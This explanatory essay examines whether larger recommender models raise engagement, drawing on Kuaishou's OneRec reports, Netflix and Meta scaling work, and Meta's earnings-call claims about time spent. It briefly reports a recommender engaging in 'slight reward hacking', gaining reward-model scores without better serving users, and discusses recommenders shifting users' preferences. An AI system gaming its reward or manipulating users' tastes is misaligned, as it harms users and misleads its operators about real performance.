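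*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2022) addresses this difficulty. It proposes that designers predict, before launch, how a recommender would shift its users' preferences and compare that with a shift they consider safe, such as the one that would happen without the recommender's influence. In the paper's simulations, recommenders penalised for straying from the safe shift avoided manipulation and still generated engagement. People still have to judge which shifts are safe.

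Optimizing over a longer horizon can also make a recommender less exploitative. Misleading thumbnails attract clicks but drive viewers away later, so a system that counts later visits should show fewer of them. Pinterest's penalty for quickly abandoned pins is meant to have the same effect.

The live systems have had different opportunities to reshape their users. YouTube's reward covered only 4 to 10 hours, so the system could gain little from a change in taste that takes weeks. Kuaishou's return-time system optimises over many sessions, which gives it more incentive to change tastes, but it controls only eight weights. It can favour videos likely to get long views over videos likely to get likes, but it cannot directly steer a user toward a chosen topic or opinion.

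Ditum (2019), in *How YouTube's algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*, repeats a New York Times report that Minmin Chen, the lead author of the REINFORCE paper, told a conference that the system could "lead the users towards a different state". Ditum takes this often-quoted remark as a boast about manipulation. In reinforcement learning, though, "state" is the technical word for the system's summary of a user, and Chen was contrasting the method with recommending familiar content. The correction for old logs did nearly triple the share of proposals from outside the most frequently proposed videos. The remark shows that the engineers wanted to change what people watched, but not that they changed what people wanted.

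No platform appears to have published a test of whether a long-horizon recommender shifts its users' preferences. The YouTube and Kuaishou experiments measured viewing and return visits but did not survey users about their preferences before and after. The 2023 experiment on X found that a ranked feed changed political opinions, but it compared ranking with no ranking, so it does not show whether a longer horizon makes the change larger.

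Kuaishou's gain grew slowly over 100 days, as one would expect if users were forming new habits or if the model was still learning. A test could separate these explanations by giving both groups the same recommender at the end. The gap between the groups should close quickly if the model had only become better at choosing weights, but some of it would last if the users had changed. To test the effect of the horizon itself, the two groups' recommenders would have to differ only in γ.

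## Do larger generative recommenders get more engagement?

Language models have improved so regularly with size that developers can forecast much of the next model's improvement before training it. Since about 2024, engineers at Meta, Kuaishou, Netflix and other companies have looked for the same regularity in recommenders. If each tenfold increase in size raised engagement by a predictable amount, that would be better evidence that capability drives engagement than separate upgrades, each with its own baseline. But most published scaling curves show how well models predict behaviour in logged data, and few companies have published tests of different model sizes on live users.

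### How a recommender generates a video

A language model writes by choosing tokens, which are words or parts of words, one at a time from a fixed list. A generative recommender chooses items in the same way. Kuaishou has billions of videos, too many for one list, so its engineers give each video a short code and train the model to produce the code.

*OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company builds these codes. Each video starts as an embedding that reflects its content and the behaviour of the people who watched it. Software sorts the videos into 8,192 equal-sized groups by the similarity of their embeddings, and a video's group number becomes its first token. It then subtracts the group's average embedding from the video's own and sorts the remainders into another 8,192 groups to get the second token. It repeats the subtraction and sorting to get the third.

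Suppose an embedding were a single number, 7.3, and each round had only three groups. If the averages in the first round are 0, 5 and 10, the video joins the group at 5, which leaves a remainder of 2.3. If the averages in the second round are −2, 0 and 2, it joins the group at 2, which leaves 0.3 for the third round to describe. Each token adds finer detail. Three rounds with 8,192 groups each allow about 550 billion codes. Similar videos tend to share their first tokens, so the model can recommend a new video partly from what it has learned about similar ones.

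To make a recommendation, a transformer reads the codes of videos that the user watched or liked, 256 of them in the first version, and calculates

P(video) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ given s₁) × P(s₃ given s₁ and s₂)

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the three tokens and every probability also depends on the user's history. If the probabilities are 10%, 30% and 95%, the video's probability is 2.85%. The software keeps the 128 most probable partial codes at each step, so it ends with a list of candidates. Some codes match no video. In a later version, reinforcement learning pushed the share of valid codes below 50%, and Kuaishou restored it to 95% by adding a reward for producing real videos.

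Training adjusts the model to make the correct tokens more probable. The usual score is the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss is better, since a probability of 4% gives a loss of 3.2 and 5% gives 3.0.

### Scaling curves with and without a ceiling

Two Meta papers from 2024 did much to bring scaling laws into the field. One introduced Wukong, a non-generative model that ranks candidates by combining user and item features in stacked layers. According to *Exploring Scaling Laws of CTR Model for Online Performance Improvement* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), enlarging older click-prediction models had not been enough to make them scale, so Meta needed a new architecture. The other paper, *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, introduced HSTU, a generative recommender whose predictions improved steadily with training computation.

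People often cite the HSTU paper for a 12.4% gain in live tests. Its abstract doesn't name the metric, which appears to be the main engagement action on the product tested, not time spent. The gain is measured against Meta's older kind of ranking model, so it doesn't show what a larger HSTU adds over a smaller one.

Later work at Meta fits both models with a curve that has no limit. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, use

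loss = a × Nᵇ × Dᶜ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and b and c are negative. If b were −0.01, every tenfold increase in parameters would cut the loss by 2.3%, however large the model already was. The curve accounted for about 99% of the variation in Wukong's loss, and the same form still fitted after the researchers changed the model's architecture or training method.

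Engineers use the curve to decide which changes are worth a full training run. In one case, giving a recommender the genres of films made its predictions worse at a small training scale but better at full scale, so a single small test would have misled the engineers. These experiments are offline, despite the paper's title.

A Netflix team found that the shape of the curve matters more as models grow. Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, compared two formulas for a performance score P. The first, which they attribute to the HSTU paper, is log-linear:

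P = a log N + b

Each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount to the score. The second has a ceiling, P₀:

P = P₀ − (N/N₀)⁻ᵃ

N₀ and a are fitted numbers. Each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the ceiling. The score is mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct title, so a model that ranks the correct title fourth gets 0.25 for that prediction.

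Over a limited range, the two curves can look similar. In the invented example below, the ceiling is 0.60 and each tenfold increase in parameters halves the gap to it. The last column shows the log-linear curve that best fits the four sizes up to 1 billion parameters.

| Parameters | Score with a ceiling | Log-linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.500 | 0.510 |
| 10 million | 0.550 | 0.539 |
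| 100 million | 0.575 | 0.568 |
| 1 billion | 0.588 | 0.596 |
| 10 billion | 0.594 | 0.625 |
| 100 billion | 0.597 | 0.654 |
| 1 trillion | 0.598 | 0.683 |

The log-linear curve and the curve with a ceiling never differ by more than about 0.011 up to 1 billion parameters. Between 1 billion and 1 trillion, the log-linear curve predicts a gain of 0.086, about eight times the 0.011 predicted by the curve with a ceiling.

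Xu and colleagues varied only the size of the model's main network, up to 1 billion parameters, and kept the data and evaluation fixed. They fitted a ceiling for each of three types of Netflix recommendation task: 0.311 for predicting long-term taste, 0.604 for short-term engagement and 1.075 for behaviour that depends on timing or availability, such as a launch. The short-term task was already close to its ceiling, so a larger model would probably do little better on it, while the long-term task still had room to improve.

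The ceilings are uncertain. A mean reciprocal rank can't exceed 1, so the estimate of 1.075 is an error, as the researchers acknowledge. The formula with a ceiling cut the typical fitting error by 48%, 62% and 15% on the three tasks. But it has one more adjustable number than the log-linear formula and can produce nearly the same curve, so it should fit at least as well on any data. The evidence for a ceiling is therefore good for short-term engagement and weak for timing. A ceiling also applies only to a particular dataset and training method. Lai and colleagues, who work on advertising at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, found that their model levelled off at an AUC of about 0.72 as they enlarged it or gave it longer user histories, but that adding training examples raised the limit.

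### From the curve to live users

Xu and colleagues used "shadow" traffic to compare a model with 1 billion parameters with one that had 2 million. For a week, Netflix sent real requests from 1 million users to the new model and logged its answers. The larger model's mean reciprocal rank was 22.5% higher for long-term taste, 11.3% higher for short-term engagement and 7.4% higher for timing. Users kept seeing the existing recommendations, so the test could not show whether the larger model increased engagement. The paper mentions positive results in several A/B tests but gives no figures.

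The two models differed in more than size. For example, the larger one trained to predict several of the titles a user watched next, with less weight on later ones, while the smaller one trained to predict only the next title. In a separate comparison, this change alone raised the long-term score by 19.6% when the model answered requests immediately, though it lowered the other two scores. Much of the 22.5% may come from the new training target.

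Larger models can also lose accuracy once they go live. They are slow and expensive to run, so companies often calculate and store recommendations in advance. Xu and colleagues simulated the resulting delay by replaying old requests. The score for short-term engagement fell by 31% when recommendations were a day old and by 41% when they were two days old. The score for long-term taste fell by at most 4%. A company that had to store a larger model's output for a day could lose more on short-term engagement than the 11.3% it gained from using the larger model.

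Meituan tried to avoid the delay by having a small model learn from a large one. Lai and colleagues' largest model had 129 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and read 1,000 past actions per user, but it was too slow to use. Their small model had 3 million parameters and read 100 actions. They trained a faster version of the small model to match both the large model's predictions and users' clicks. Its AUC was 0.7139, compared with 0.7098 for the original small model. This was a large improvement, since people in the field regard a gain of 0.001 as significant.

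In a three-week live test, the original small model raised the click-through rate on ads by 2.67% over Meituan's existing model, and the version taught by the large model raised it by 2.81%. Nearly all of the gain came from the new architecture, and learning from a model about 40 times larger added 0.14%. Lai and colleagues publish no confidence interval, so the 0.14% difference could be chance.

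Chen and colleagues at Meta cite a more generous rule of thumb from the HSTU paper, that a 0.1% cut in loss typically raises headline company metrics by more than 0.5%. The rule comes from Meta's own products. It applies elsewhere only if the loss measures the same thing, and Kuaishou's results show how badly it can fail otherwise.

### OneRec at Kuaishou

Kuaishou has published the fullest record of a generative recommender in use. Deng and colleagues tested the first version of its recommender, OneRec, on 1% of the main app's traffic. OneRec finds and ranks candidates with one model, and they compared it with the company's existing pipeline, which used separate models for the two steps. They tested two sizes of OneRec, then the larger one again with additional training.

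| Model | Total watch time | Average viewing time per video |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion parameters | +0.57% | +4.26% |
| 1 billion parameters | +1.21% | +5.01% |
| 1 billion parameters with extra training | +1.68% | +6.56% |

The tenfold increase in parameters therefore added 0.64% to watch time (1.0121/1.0057). The extra training added another 0.46%, nearly three quarters as much, without enlarging the model. For 1% of the training examples, the model generated 128 lists of videos for a user, and a separate reward model predicted how much the user would watch and like each list. Training then favoured the best-scoring list over the worst.

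Viewing time per video rose much more than total watch time. If the two measures cover the same videos, people watched about 5% fewer videos with the best version (1.0168/1.0656). Part of the gain may have come from recommending longer videos. Deng and colleagues write that OneRec did less well on likes. They don't report confidence intervals or how long the test ran.

A tenfold increase in parameters also doesn't mean a tenfold increase in computation. The 1-billion-parameter model has 24 sub-networks, or experts, in each layer of one part of the network, and each token passes through only two of them, so about 13% of the parameters are active at a time. Companies pay for computation, so the gain per dollar could look better than the gain per parameter.

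The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a redesigned system and a larger live test, which covered 5% of traffic for a week on the main Kuaishou app and on a simpler version, Kuaishou Lite. The generative model alone roughly matched the old pipeline on time spent in the app, which rose by 0.01% on Kuaishou and 0.06% on Lite, both below the report's 0.1% threshold for significance. Likes fell by 2.00% on Kuaishou and 2.64% on Lite.

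OneRec increased engagement only when a reward model chose among the videos it generated. Time in the app then rose by 0.54% on Kuaishou and 1.24% on Kuaishou Lite, and likes rose too. Much like an ordinary ranker, the reward model combines several predicted responses into one score. Generating candidates and then ranking them is close to the two-step design that OneRec was supposed to replace, so the result is stronger evidence for combining the two models than for using the generative model alone. Kuaishou had a reason to switch even without a gain in engagement, because OneRec cost about a tenth as much to operate as the old pipeline.

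On Kuaishou, watch time rose by 1.98% but time in the app rose by only 0.54%. On Lite, the increases were 3.28% and 1.24%. Some of the extra viewing presumably replaced other activities in the app, such as reading comments. If the same proportions applied to the first OneRec test, the 0.64% increase in watch time from making the model ten times larger would mean about 0.2% more time in the app, or about 14 seconds a day for somebody who spends two hours there.

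The report's other live tests show that changing the target can have a larger effect than changing the model's size. When engineers selected only for the predicted chance that a user would keep watching a video, and generated 512 candidates instead of 32, time in the app went from 0.10% below the old pipeline's to 1.66% above it. But users viewed 15.5% fewer videos than with the old pipeline. Kuaishou judged that such a fall could mean worse recommendations, and it adopted a reward that balanced several user responses instead.

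In another experiment, the model learned from videos it generated itself instead of videos generated by a fixed earlier version. The predicted chance of continued viewing rose by 5.6%, but the gain in app time rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%. The report attributes this to "slight reward hacking", meaning that the model learned to get higher scores from the reward model without pleasing users much more.

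### OneRec-V2 and a 2026 successor

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives increases in app time of 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite, relative to the first OneRec system rather than the old pipeline. Reports of these gains often leave out that baseline. The gains come on top of the earlier ones, but the caution about adding up successive Netflix gains applies here too.

OneRec-V2 is the version that Kuaishou scaled furthest. The first system spent over 97% of its computation on processing the user's history, so engineers simplified that part and cut total computation by 94%. They could then train models with up to 8 billion parameters. The loss followed a smooth curve:

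loss = 3.13 + 3,660 / N^0.489

The measured loss fell from 3.57 at 0.1 billion parameters to 3.27 at 1 billion and 3.19 at 8 billion. For 1 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.13 + 0.145 = 3.275, close to the measured loss. The fitted floor is 3.13, so most of the possible improvement from size alone had already happened by 1 billion.

But the live test used only the 1-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't show how the 8-billion-parameter model would affect engagement. Compared with the first system, the tested model read a history about six times longer and trained on users' actual responses. A video counted as a success if the user watched it for unusually long compared with other videos of similar length in her history. This adjustment reduces the incentive to recommend long videos just because people spend more minutes on them.

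The report also shows how noisy these tests are. Engineers tested a smaller, 0.5-billion-parameter version of OneRec-V2 twice, with reportedly the same settings. App time rose by 0.227% and then 0.299% on Kuaishou, and by 0.353% and then 0.213% on Lite. Comments on Kuaishou rose by 6.4% in one test and 0.9% in the other. The measured change in app time can therefore vary by around 0.1 percentage points without any change to the model, while the whole effect of a new version is about half a percent.

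OneRec-V2 handled only some of the test group's requests in the main test, but all of them in a separate test on 1% of traffic. The increase in app time was similar to the main test's on Kuaishou, at 0.405%, and larger on Lite, at 0.958%. But views of newly posted videos fell by 44.7% on Kuaishou and 36.7% on Lite. The short codes were supposed to help the model recommend new videos, but it recommended them much less than its predecessor had. The test lasted one week, which is too short to show whether this would reduce engagement later, for example because creators who get no views stop posting.

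*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that addresses this problem by generating candidates with one shared model and several small add-ons, which specialise in watch time, shares or new videos. Each add-on fills a fixed portion of a list of 512 candidates, and the software prevents them from choosing the same videos. In a live test, app time per device rose by 0.37%, the number of users who returned on the seventh day by 0.19%, and the measure for new videos by 2.09%. The improvement came from specialisation rather than from a much larger model.

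### What a tenfold increase in size is worth

The table compares the increase in size with the change in offline scores and in live engagement. A dash means no published figure.

| System | Increase in size | Offline change | Live change from the extra size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, first OneRec | 0.1 to 1 billion parameters | Accuracy up 5% to 6% at each of three steps | Watch time +0.64% |
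| Kuaishou, OneRec-V2 | 0.1 to 8 billion parameters | Loss down from 3.57 to 3.19 | — |
| Meituan, ads | Small model taught by one about 40 times larger | AUC up from 0.7098 to 0.7139 | Click-through +0.14% |
| Netflix | 2 million to 1 billion parameters | Mean reciprocal rank up 7.4% to 22.5%, partly from other changes | — |

Larger models have produced gains in live tests, but much smaller ones than offline. The contrast is clearest in Kuaishou's loss for OneRec-V2. This loss is an average over three tokens, so tripling it gives the loss for a whole video. By that measure, the model typically gave the correct video a probability of about 1 in 45,000 with 0.1 billion parameters, 1 in 18,000 with 1 billion, and 1 in 14,000 with 8 billion. The tenfold increase from 0.1 to 1 billion parameters made the correct video about two and a half times as probable, while a tenfold increase in the first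 OneRec test raised watch time by 0.64%.

The loss fell by 8.4% as the model grew from 0.1 billion to 1 billion parameters. Meta's rule of thumb, a 0.5% gain for every 0.1% fall in loss, would imply an implausible gain of 42%. The rule comes from a different kind of loss on a different platform, and neither loss nor AUC has a fixed conversion into engagement.

Much of the gap comes from what the model learns to predict. In its main training, the "correct" video is one that Kuaishou showed the user, usually because the older pipeline had chosen it. A model can therefore lower its loss by better imitating the system it is meant to replace. The *OneRec Technical Report* acknowledges that this training can't take a model past the old system, which is why Kuaishou adds rewards afterwards. Those rewards have different targets, so a scaling law fitted to the main training loss describes only how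 well the model imitates past recommendations.

Even a model that predicted people's own choices perfectly might add little watch time. Suppose a larger model becomes much surer that a user will watch the next clip from her favourite creator. Its loss falls, but if the smaller model already ranked that clip first, she watches the same clip for just as long. Engagement rises only when the better prediction changes what she sees and the new video keeps her longer than the old one would have. The number of hours in a day also limits engagement, however good the predictions are.

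Two model sizes aren't enough to show how engagement grows with model size. If each tenfold increase in parameters kept adding 0.64%, a 1-trillion-parameter model would get about 1.9% more watch time than the 1-billion-parameter model. If watch time instead followed the fitted loss curve in proportion, even an infinitely large model would add only about 0.3%, because the loss at 1 billion parameters is already 3.27 and its fitted floor is 3.13. Kuaishou would have to test its 8-billion-parameter model on users to distinguish these cases. That model would get 0.58% more watch time than the 1-billion-parameter model in the first case and about 0.2% more in the second.

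## What do Meta's reports of growing time spent show?

Most of the live tests that companies have written up raised time spent by about 2% or less. Meta has reported much larger increases to its investors. On quarterly earnings calls, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and Susan Li, the chief financial officer, often say that better recommendations got people to spend more time on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. People cite these figures as evidence that stronger recommenders get more engagement.

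### The statements since 2023

The executives' exact words come from the transcripts of Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) and *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Hutchinson's *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (2026) quotes Li's remarks for the third quarter of 2026. The wording for earlier quarters comes from summaries of the calls: MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023) and *Meta Platforms Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), and Investment Wiki's *Meta Platforms:Quarterly Results/2025 Q2*.

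The table covers six of the fifteen quarters from the start of 2023, and Meta may have claimed gains in some of the other nine.

| Quarter | App and measure | Change | Cause given | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2023 | Instagram, time | Over +40% | The Reels video format (MarketBeat) | Effect of a format |
| Q3 2024 | Facebook, time | +8% in the year to date | "AI-driven feed improvements" (MarketBeat) | Attributed gain |
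| Q3 2024 | Instagram, time | +6% in the year to date | The same | Attributed gain |
| Q2 2025 | Threads, time | No figure | Language models drive "a meaningful share" of it (Investment Wiki) | Attributed share |
| Q3 2025 | Facebook, time | +5% | Better recommendations "led to" it | Attributed gain |
| Q3 2025 | Threads, time | +10% | "ranking optimizations we made in Q3 alone" | Attributed gain |
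| Q3 2025 | Instagram, video time | Over +30% | None in the same sentence | Year-on-year growth |
| Q3 2025 | Facebook and Instagram, US time | Double digits | "continued video strength", plus non-video time on Facebook | Year-on-year growth |
| Q2 2026 | Instagram, time | Double digits | "largely driven by improvements to our Feed and Reels recommendations" | Year-on-year growth |
| Q2 2026 | Facebook, video time worldwide | +9% | None | Year-on-year growth |
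| Q2 2026 | Facebook, video time in the US and Canada | Over +10% | "driven by ranking improvements" | Year-on-year growth |
| Q2 2026 | Instagram, sessions | +0.15% | The largest Reels ranking release "drove" it | Lift of one launch |
| Q3 2026 | Instagram, Reels time | Over +4% | "our relevance launches in Q3" | Attributed gain |
| Q3 2026 | Instagram, time per user | Record high, no figure | Growth in Reels and Feed | Level |

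### Growth and attributed gains

Year-on-year growth is the change in the time people spent on an app from the same quarter a year earlier, whatever caused it. An attributed gain is the difference between the time people spent and the time Meta believes they would have spent without a particular set of changes. The lift of one launch is that difference for a single change.

Growth in time spent can differ a lot from the gains attributed to ranking changes. Suppose people spent 50 minutes a day on an app last year and spend 53 minutes now, a 6% increase. If the year's ranking changes raised time by 10%, people would have spent only about 48 minutes without them (53/1.10), less than the year before. If the changes raised time by 2%, people would have spent about 52 minutes without them, and about two thirds of the growth came from something else.

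In October 2025 Zuckerberg said that more relevant content "led to 5% more time spent on Facebook in Q3 and 10% on Threads". The Threads figure is clearer because Li tied it to ranking changes made in that quarter alone. Zuckerberg didn't make clear whether the 5% came from one quarter's changes or had built up over a longer period. The difference matters because a 5% gain every quarter would compound to about 22% in a year.

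Zuckerberg then said that video time on Instagram was up "more than 30% since last year". This is plain growth, and in only one part of the app. If video made up half of the time on Instagram and time on everything else stayed the same, 30% more video time would mean 15% more time overall. The overall increase would be smaller if people watched videos instead of looking at photos.

Zuckerberg credited only the recommendation systems, while Li credited "product work and ongoing improvements to our recommendation systems". She didn't say how much each contributed.

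Other people often drop this distinction when they repeat the numbers. PPC Land, an advertising news site, wrote that "Time spent on Facebook increased 5%" in a passage that also gave the yearly growth in daily users. It credited the recommendation systems with the increase, but a reader could easily take the 5% for the yearly growth in time spent, which Meta didn't report.

### One launch against a year's growth

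On the July 2026 call, Meta reported the effect of a single launch alongside a year's growth. Li said that the largest single ranking release on Reels so far "drove a 15 basis point increase in sessions on Instagram". A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so sessions, or visits to the app, rose by 0.15%. Time on Instagram, meanwhile, had grown by a double-digit percentage in a year, largely because of better recommendations. If n launches of that size compounded to the smallest double-digit figure, 10%, then

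1.0015ⁿ = 1.10

n = ln 1.10 / ln 1.0015 ≈ 63.6

Meta would need about 64 such launches in a year, each as large as the largest it had ever shipped. If a typical launch added 0.05%, Meta would need 191 a year.

The comparison is only illustrative, because sessions and time are different measures:

time = sessions × minutes per session

For someone who opens Instagram ten times a day, 0.15% more sessions means one extra visit every 67 days. The release may also have made each visit longer. Li said it did particularly well on reshares and time spent, but gave no figure for either, so it probably raised time spent by more than 0.15%.

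Tests at other companies suggest how much more a release might raise time than sessions. The 2025 Netflix holdback raised viewing hours about 1.8 times as much as it raised days with any viewing, and Kuaishou's reranker raised time in the app about seven times as much as it raised retention. If the Reels release raised time and sessions in the same proportion as Netflix's hours and days, it added about 0.26% to time, and 37 such launches would add 10%. With Kuaishou's proportion, it added about 1.1%, and nine launches would be enough. These estimates are rough because neither days nor retention is the same as sessions, but they show that the gap between 0.15% and 10% isn't evidence against Meta's explanation.

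The figure of 64 launches also depends on each gain lasting and none overlapping with another, which the Netflix results gave reasons to doubt. But fewer launches would be needed if ranking didn't produce the whole 10%. It may not have, since Li said only "largely", and total time also rises when more people join.

The next quarter's figure is easier to compare because it measures time. According to Hutchinson, Li said that launches in the third quarter of 2026 had raised time on Reels by over 4%. Four such quarters would raise it by 17%. If Reels accounted for half of all time on Instagram and took no time from the rest of the app, total time on Instagram would rise by about 8%. Some of the extra Reels time would probably come from the rest of the app, as some of OneRec's extra watch time did at Kuaishou.

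### What a better recommendation includes

Even if Meta is right about what caused the gains, it credits more than bigger or more capable models. The large Reels release combined faster computation with a new architecture that uses more of each person's history. Li credited the 4% gain partly to a model that ranks sequences of Reels instead of evaluating each one separately, and partly to richer data on watch time.

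Meta has also worked on showing newer posts. By mid-2026, over half of the recommended content on Instagram's main feed was less than a day old, more than double the share a year before. Li credited faster infrastructure as well as better modelling of new videos. Newer posts may keep users on Instagram longer, but a fast system with a fairly simple model could provide some of that benefit.

Meta has said little about whether larger models alone will raise time spent. In July 2026, Li said its researchers had trained a large model on recommendation data and seen "healthy scaling laws". She described this as a research milestone but gave no scaling curve and no results from live users, so Meta's model could have the same gap between prediction and watch time as Kuaishou's.

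### Advertising gains

Meta reports gains from its advertising models on the same earnings calls, and these are easy to confuse with gains in time spent. In the second quarter of 2025, according to AdExchanger, improvements to the advertising system produced roughly 5% more ad conversions (purchases or other actions that the advertiser wants) on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook. One quarter later, Zuckerberg credited recommendations with a 5% increase in time spent on Facebook.

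The advertising gains have sometimes been much larger than the gains in time. In July 2026 Meta credited its advertising models with 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook. PPC Land compares the increase in clicks with a 3.5% rise in the last quarter of 2025. These numbers show that Meta got better at choosing ads, but they don't show that people stayed longer. A person who clicks on an ad and buys something may leave the app sooner.

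The number of ads shown is closer to a measure of use, but it also depends on how many ads Meta shows per minute. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported 10% more ad impressions than a year earlier and 3% more daily users. Impressions per daily user therefore rose by about 7% (1.10/1.03). Each user could have spent 7% more time at the same number of ads per minute, or the same time with 7% more ads per minute. Time could also have risen by more than 7% if people moved to parts of the apps that show fewer ads.

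### What Meta hasn't published

In the prepared remarks on the 2025 and 2026 calls, neither executive said how Meta had measured any of the gains in time spent. They didn't give the number of users, the length of any test or a confidence interval. They also gave no figures in minutes, so an outsider can't convert a percentage into time or check one quarter's claim against the next.

The most important omission from Meta's reports is the baseline. Meta may have kept some users on the recommender from the start of the quarter and compared them with everyone else at the end, as Netflix did, or it may have combined the lifts from separate A/B tests. The second method can overstate the lasting gain. For example, 20 launches with a measured lift of 0.25% each compound to 5.1%. If a fifth of each lift came from novelty and faded, the lasting gain would be about 4.1%. A confidence interval would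 help less, because Meta can test on millions of people and chance is unlikely to produce a 5% difference.

It is also unclear whether a gain on one app reduced time spent on another. Better ranking on Threads might take time from Instagram, as Instagram's ranking took some from TikTok and YouTube in 2020. A test that counted only minutes on Threads would record the time taken from Instagram as a gain.

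In October 2025, Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak asked Li for "early quantifiable signals" from A/B tests of planned improvements. She cited growth in advertising conversions but described no test of time spent.

### Whether to believe the attribution

Meta has withheld ranking, or parts of it, from some users before, so it can measure how much a quarter's ranking changes add to time spent. Li's figures are also fairly specific. She credited ranking with the growth of Facebook video in the United States and Canada but gave no cause for the worldwide figure. She also disclosed that the largest Reels release had changed sessions by only 0.15%, which she would have left out if she wanted only to impress. Publicizing growth in time spent also has drawbacks for Meta, which in 2026 was settling claims by US states over teenagers' mental health.

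But Meta makes these reports to investors, and it needs them to accept very high spending. Recommendations that raise time spent are part of its case for that spending. Meta expected capital expenditure of $70 billion to $72 billion for 2025 and, by October 2026, $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026. Zuckerberg argued in 2025 that if Meta built more computing capacity than its AI research needed, it could use much of the rest to improve recommendations and ads. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Meta likewise credited AI investments with extra advertising revenue "through stronger engagement, better recommendations, and more efficient monetization".

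The executives also choose what to report, and they have changed the measure repeatedly. The 2024 figures cover the year to date, the Threads figure covers one quarter, and the figure for late 2026 covers only Reels, so they can't be combined into a record of progress. If ranking changes did not increase time spent on Facebook in some quarter, the executives might not mention it.

The gains are large compared with those found in experiments elsewhere. In the 2020 experiment, people with the ranked feed spent about 26% more time on Facebook than people with a chronological feed (1.73/1.37).

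The reported gains of 8% in 2024 and 5% in 2025 compound to 13%. That would be half as much as all of Facebook's ranking had added by 2020, even though the reports are partial. The total could be accurate, because Facebook now recommends far more video from strangers than it did then, but we would also expect a total this large if some of the quarterly gains fade or overlap.

Meta's ranking changes probably did raise time on its apps, by several percent in some quarters. The Threads figure and the 4% for Reels are the most credible, because each refers to launches in a stated quarter, whose effect an ordinary experiment could measure. Li's claim that Instagram's double-digit growth over a year came "largely" from recommendations is weaker. To support it, Meta would need to know how much time people would have spent with the previous year's recommender, and to separate the recommender's effect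 from those of a larger supply of Reels, the appeal of the format and having friends on the app. Li may have relied on such a comparison, but Meta hasn't published one.

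## How much engagement growth comes from something other than the model?

Meta's executives credit better recommendations with much of the recent growth in time on its apps. But people can spend more time on an app whose recommender hasn't improved. The company may have changed the interface, gained more content to show, or attracted more of a user's friends. It may also have kept the same kind of model and optimized it for a different measure.

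### Autoplay, endless scroll and notifications

Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. Brennan Schaffner, Marshini Chetty and colleagues tested its effect on 76 US Netflix users in *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2024). Turning autoplay off significantly reduced average daily viewing and average session length, with no change to the recommender. The sample was small, and people who have just changed a setting for a study may watch more deliberately than usual. The experiment is therefore better evidence that autoplay increases viewing than of the size of the increase.

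On Netflix, autoplay often just starts the next episode of a series, which requires no recommender. On a short-video app, autoplay starts the clip that the recommender picks, so the two features depend on each other. If clips average 30 seconds, somebody who watches for 134 minutes a day sees 268 of them. Each clip is a new choice for the recommender and produces a reaction it can learn from, whereas an evening of films provides only a handful of each. After a poor choice, the viewer only has to swipe, not search, so she is less likely to give up. The same improvement in prediction can therefore add more viewing time on an autoplaying feed than on a page of thumbnails.

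Endless scroll removes the bottom of the page, where readers would otherwise decide whether to continue. Platforms adopted it long ago, and none seems to have published a large test of removing it. Its effect must depend on the ranker, because few people keep scrolling through posts that bore them.

Notifications bring people back to an app they have closed. *Notifications: Why Less Is More* (2022), by Facebook's data scientists, describes a long test in which some users were sent only the few notifications most likely to matter to them. These users used the app less at first, but the loss shrank over the following year and eventually became a gain, and they were more satisfied. A company that ran the test for only two weeks would have concluded that it should send more notifications.

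Recommenders now help choose notifications too. Kuaishou says in its *Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* that AI improved its push notifications and led more users to open the app. The model that produced this gain is separate from the one that orders the feed.

### A larger pool of content

In 2020, researchers removed reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds, which provides a useful test of content supply. The ranking algorithm stayed the same but had fewer posts to choose from, and these people spent about 5% less time on Facebook. Reshares may be unusually engaging, so removing another kind of post might have had a smaller effect.

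Supply also changes how much a better ranker is worth. Suppose that a user's enjoyment of the videos in a pool follows a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average, and that the ranker's scores have a correlation of r with her enjoyment. If the app shows her the video with the highest score, her expected enjoyment is

value = r × m(N)

where N is the number of videos and m(N) is the average highest value in N random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 2.51 for 100 videos and 3.85 for 10,000. The table shows the result for a weaker ranker and a stronger one.

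| Ranker | 100 videos | 10,000 videos |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.16 |
| Correlation of 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.54 |

Improving the ranker adds 0.25 when there are 100 videos and 0.39 when there are 10,000. Enlarging the pool also adds more when the ranker is stronger.

This makes it hard to divide the credit when both change. Moving from the weaker ranker and small pool to the stronger ranker and large pool adds 0.79. The stronger ranker alone would have added 0.25 and the larger pool alone 0.40. The remaining 0.13 exists only because both changed, so a company could correctly credit it to either its model or its creators.

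When feeds began to show posts from accounts that users don't follow, the pool of posts to choose from grew from a few hundred a day to many millions. The larger pool would have been useless without a good ranker, since nobody wants to read every public post in chronological order, but it also gave the ranker much more to work with. Meta credits better recommendations for growth in time spent on Reels, though that growth also depends on the people who make Reels.

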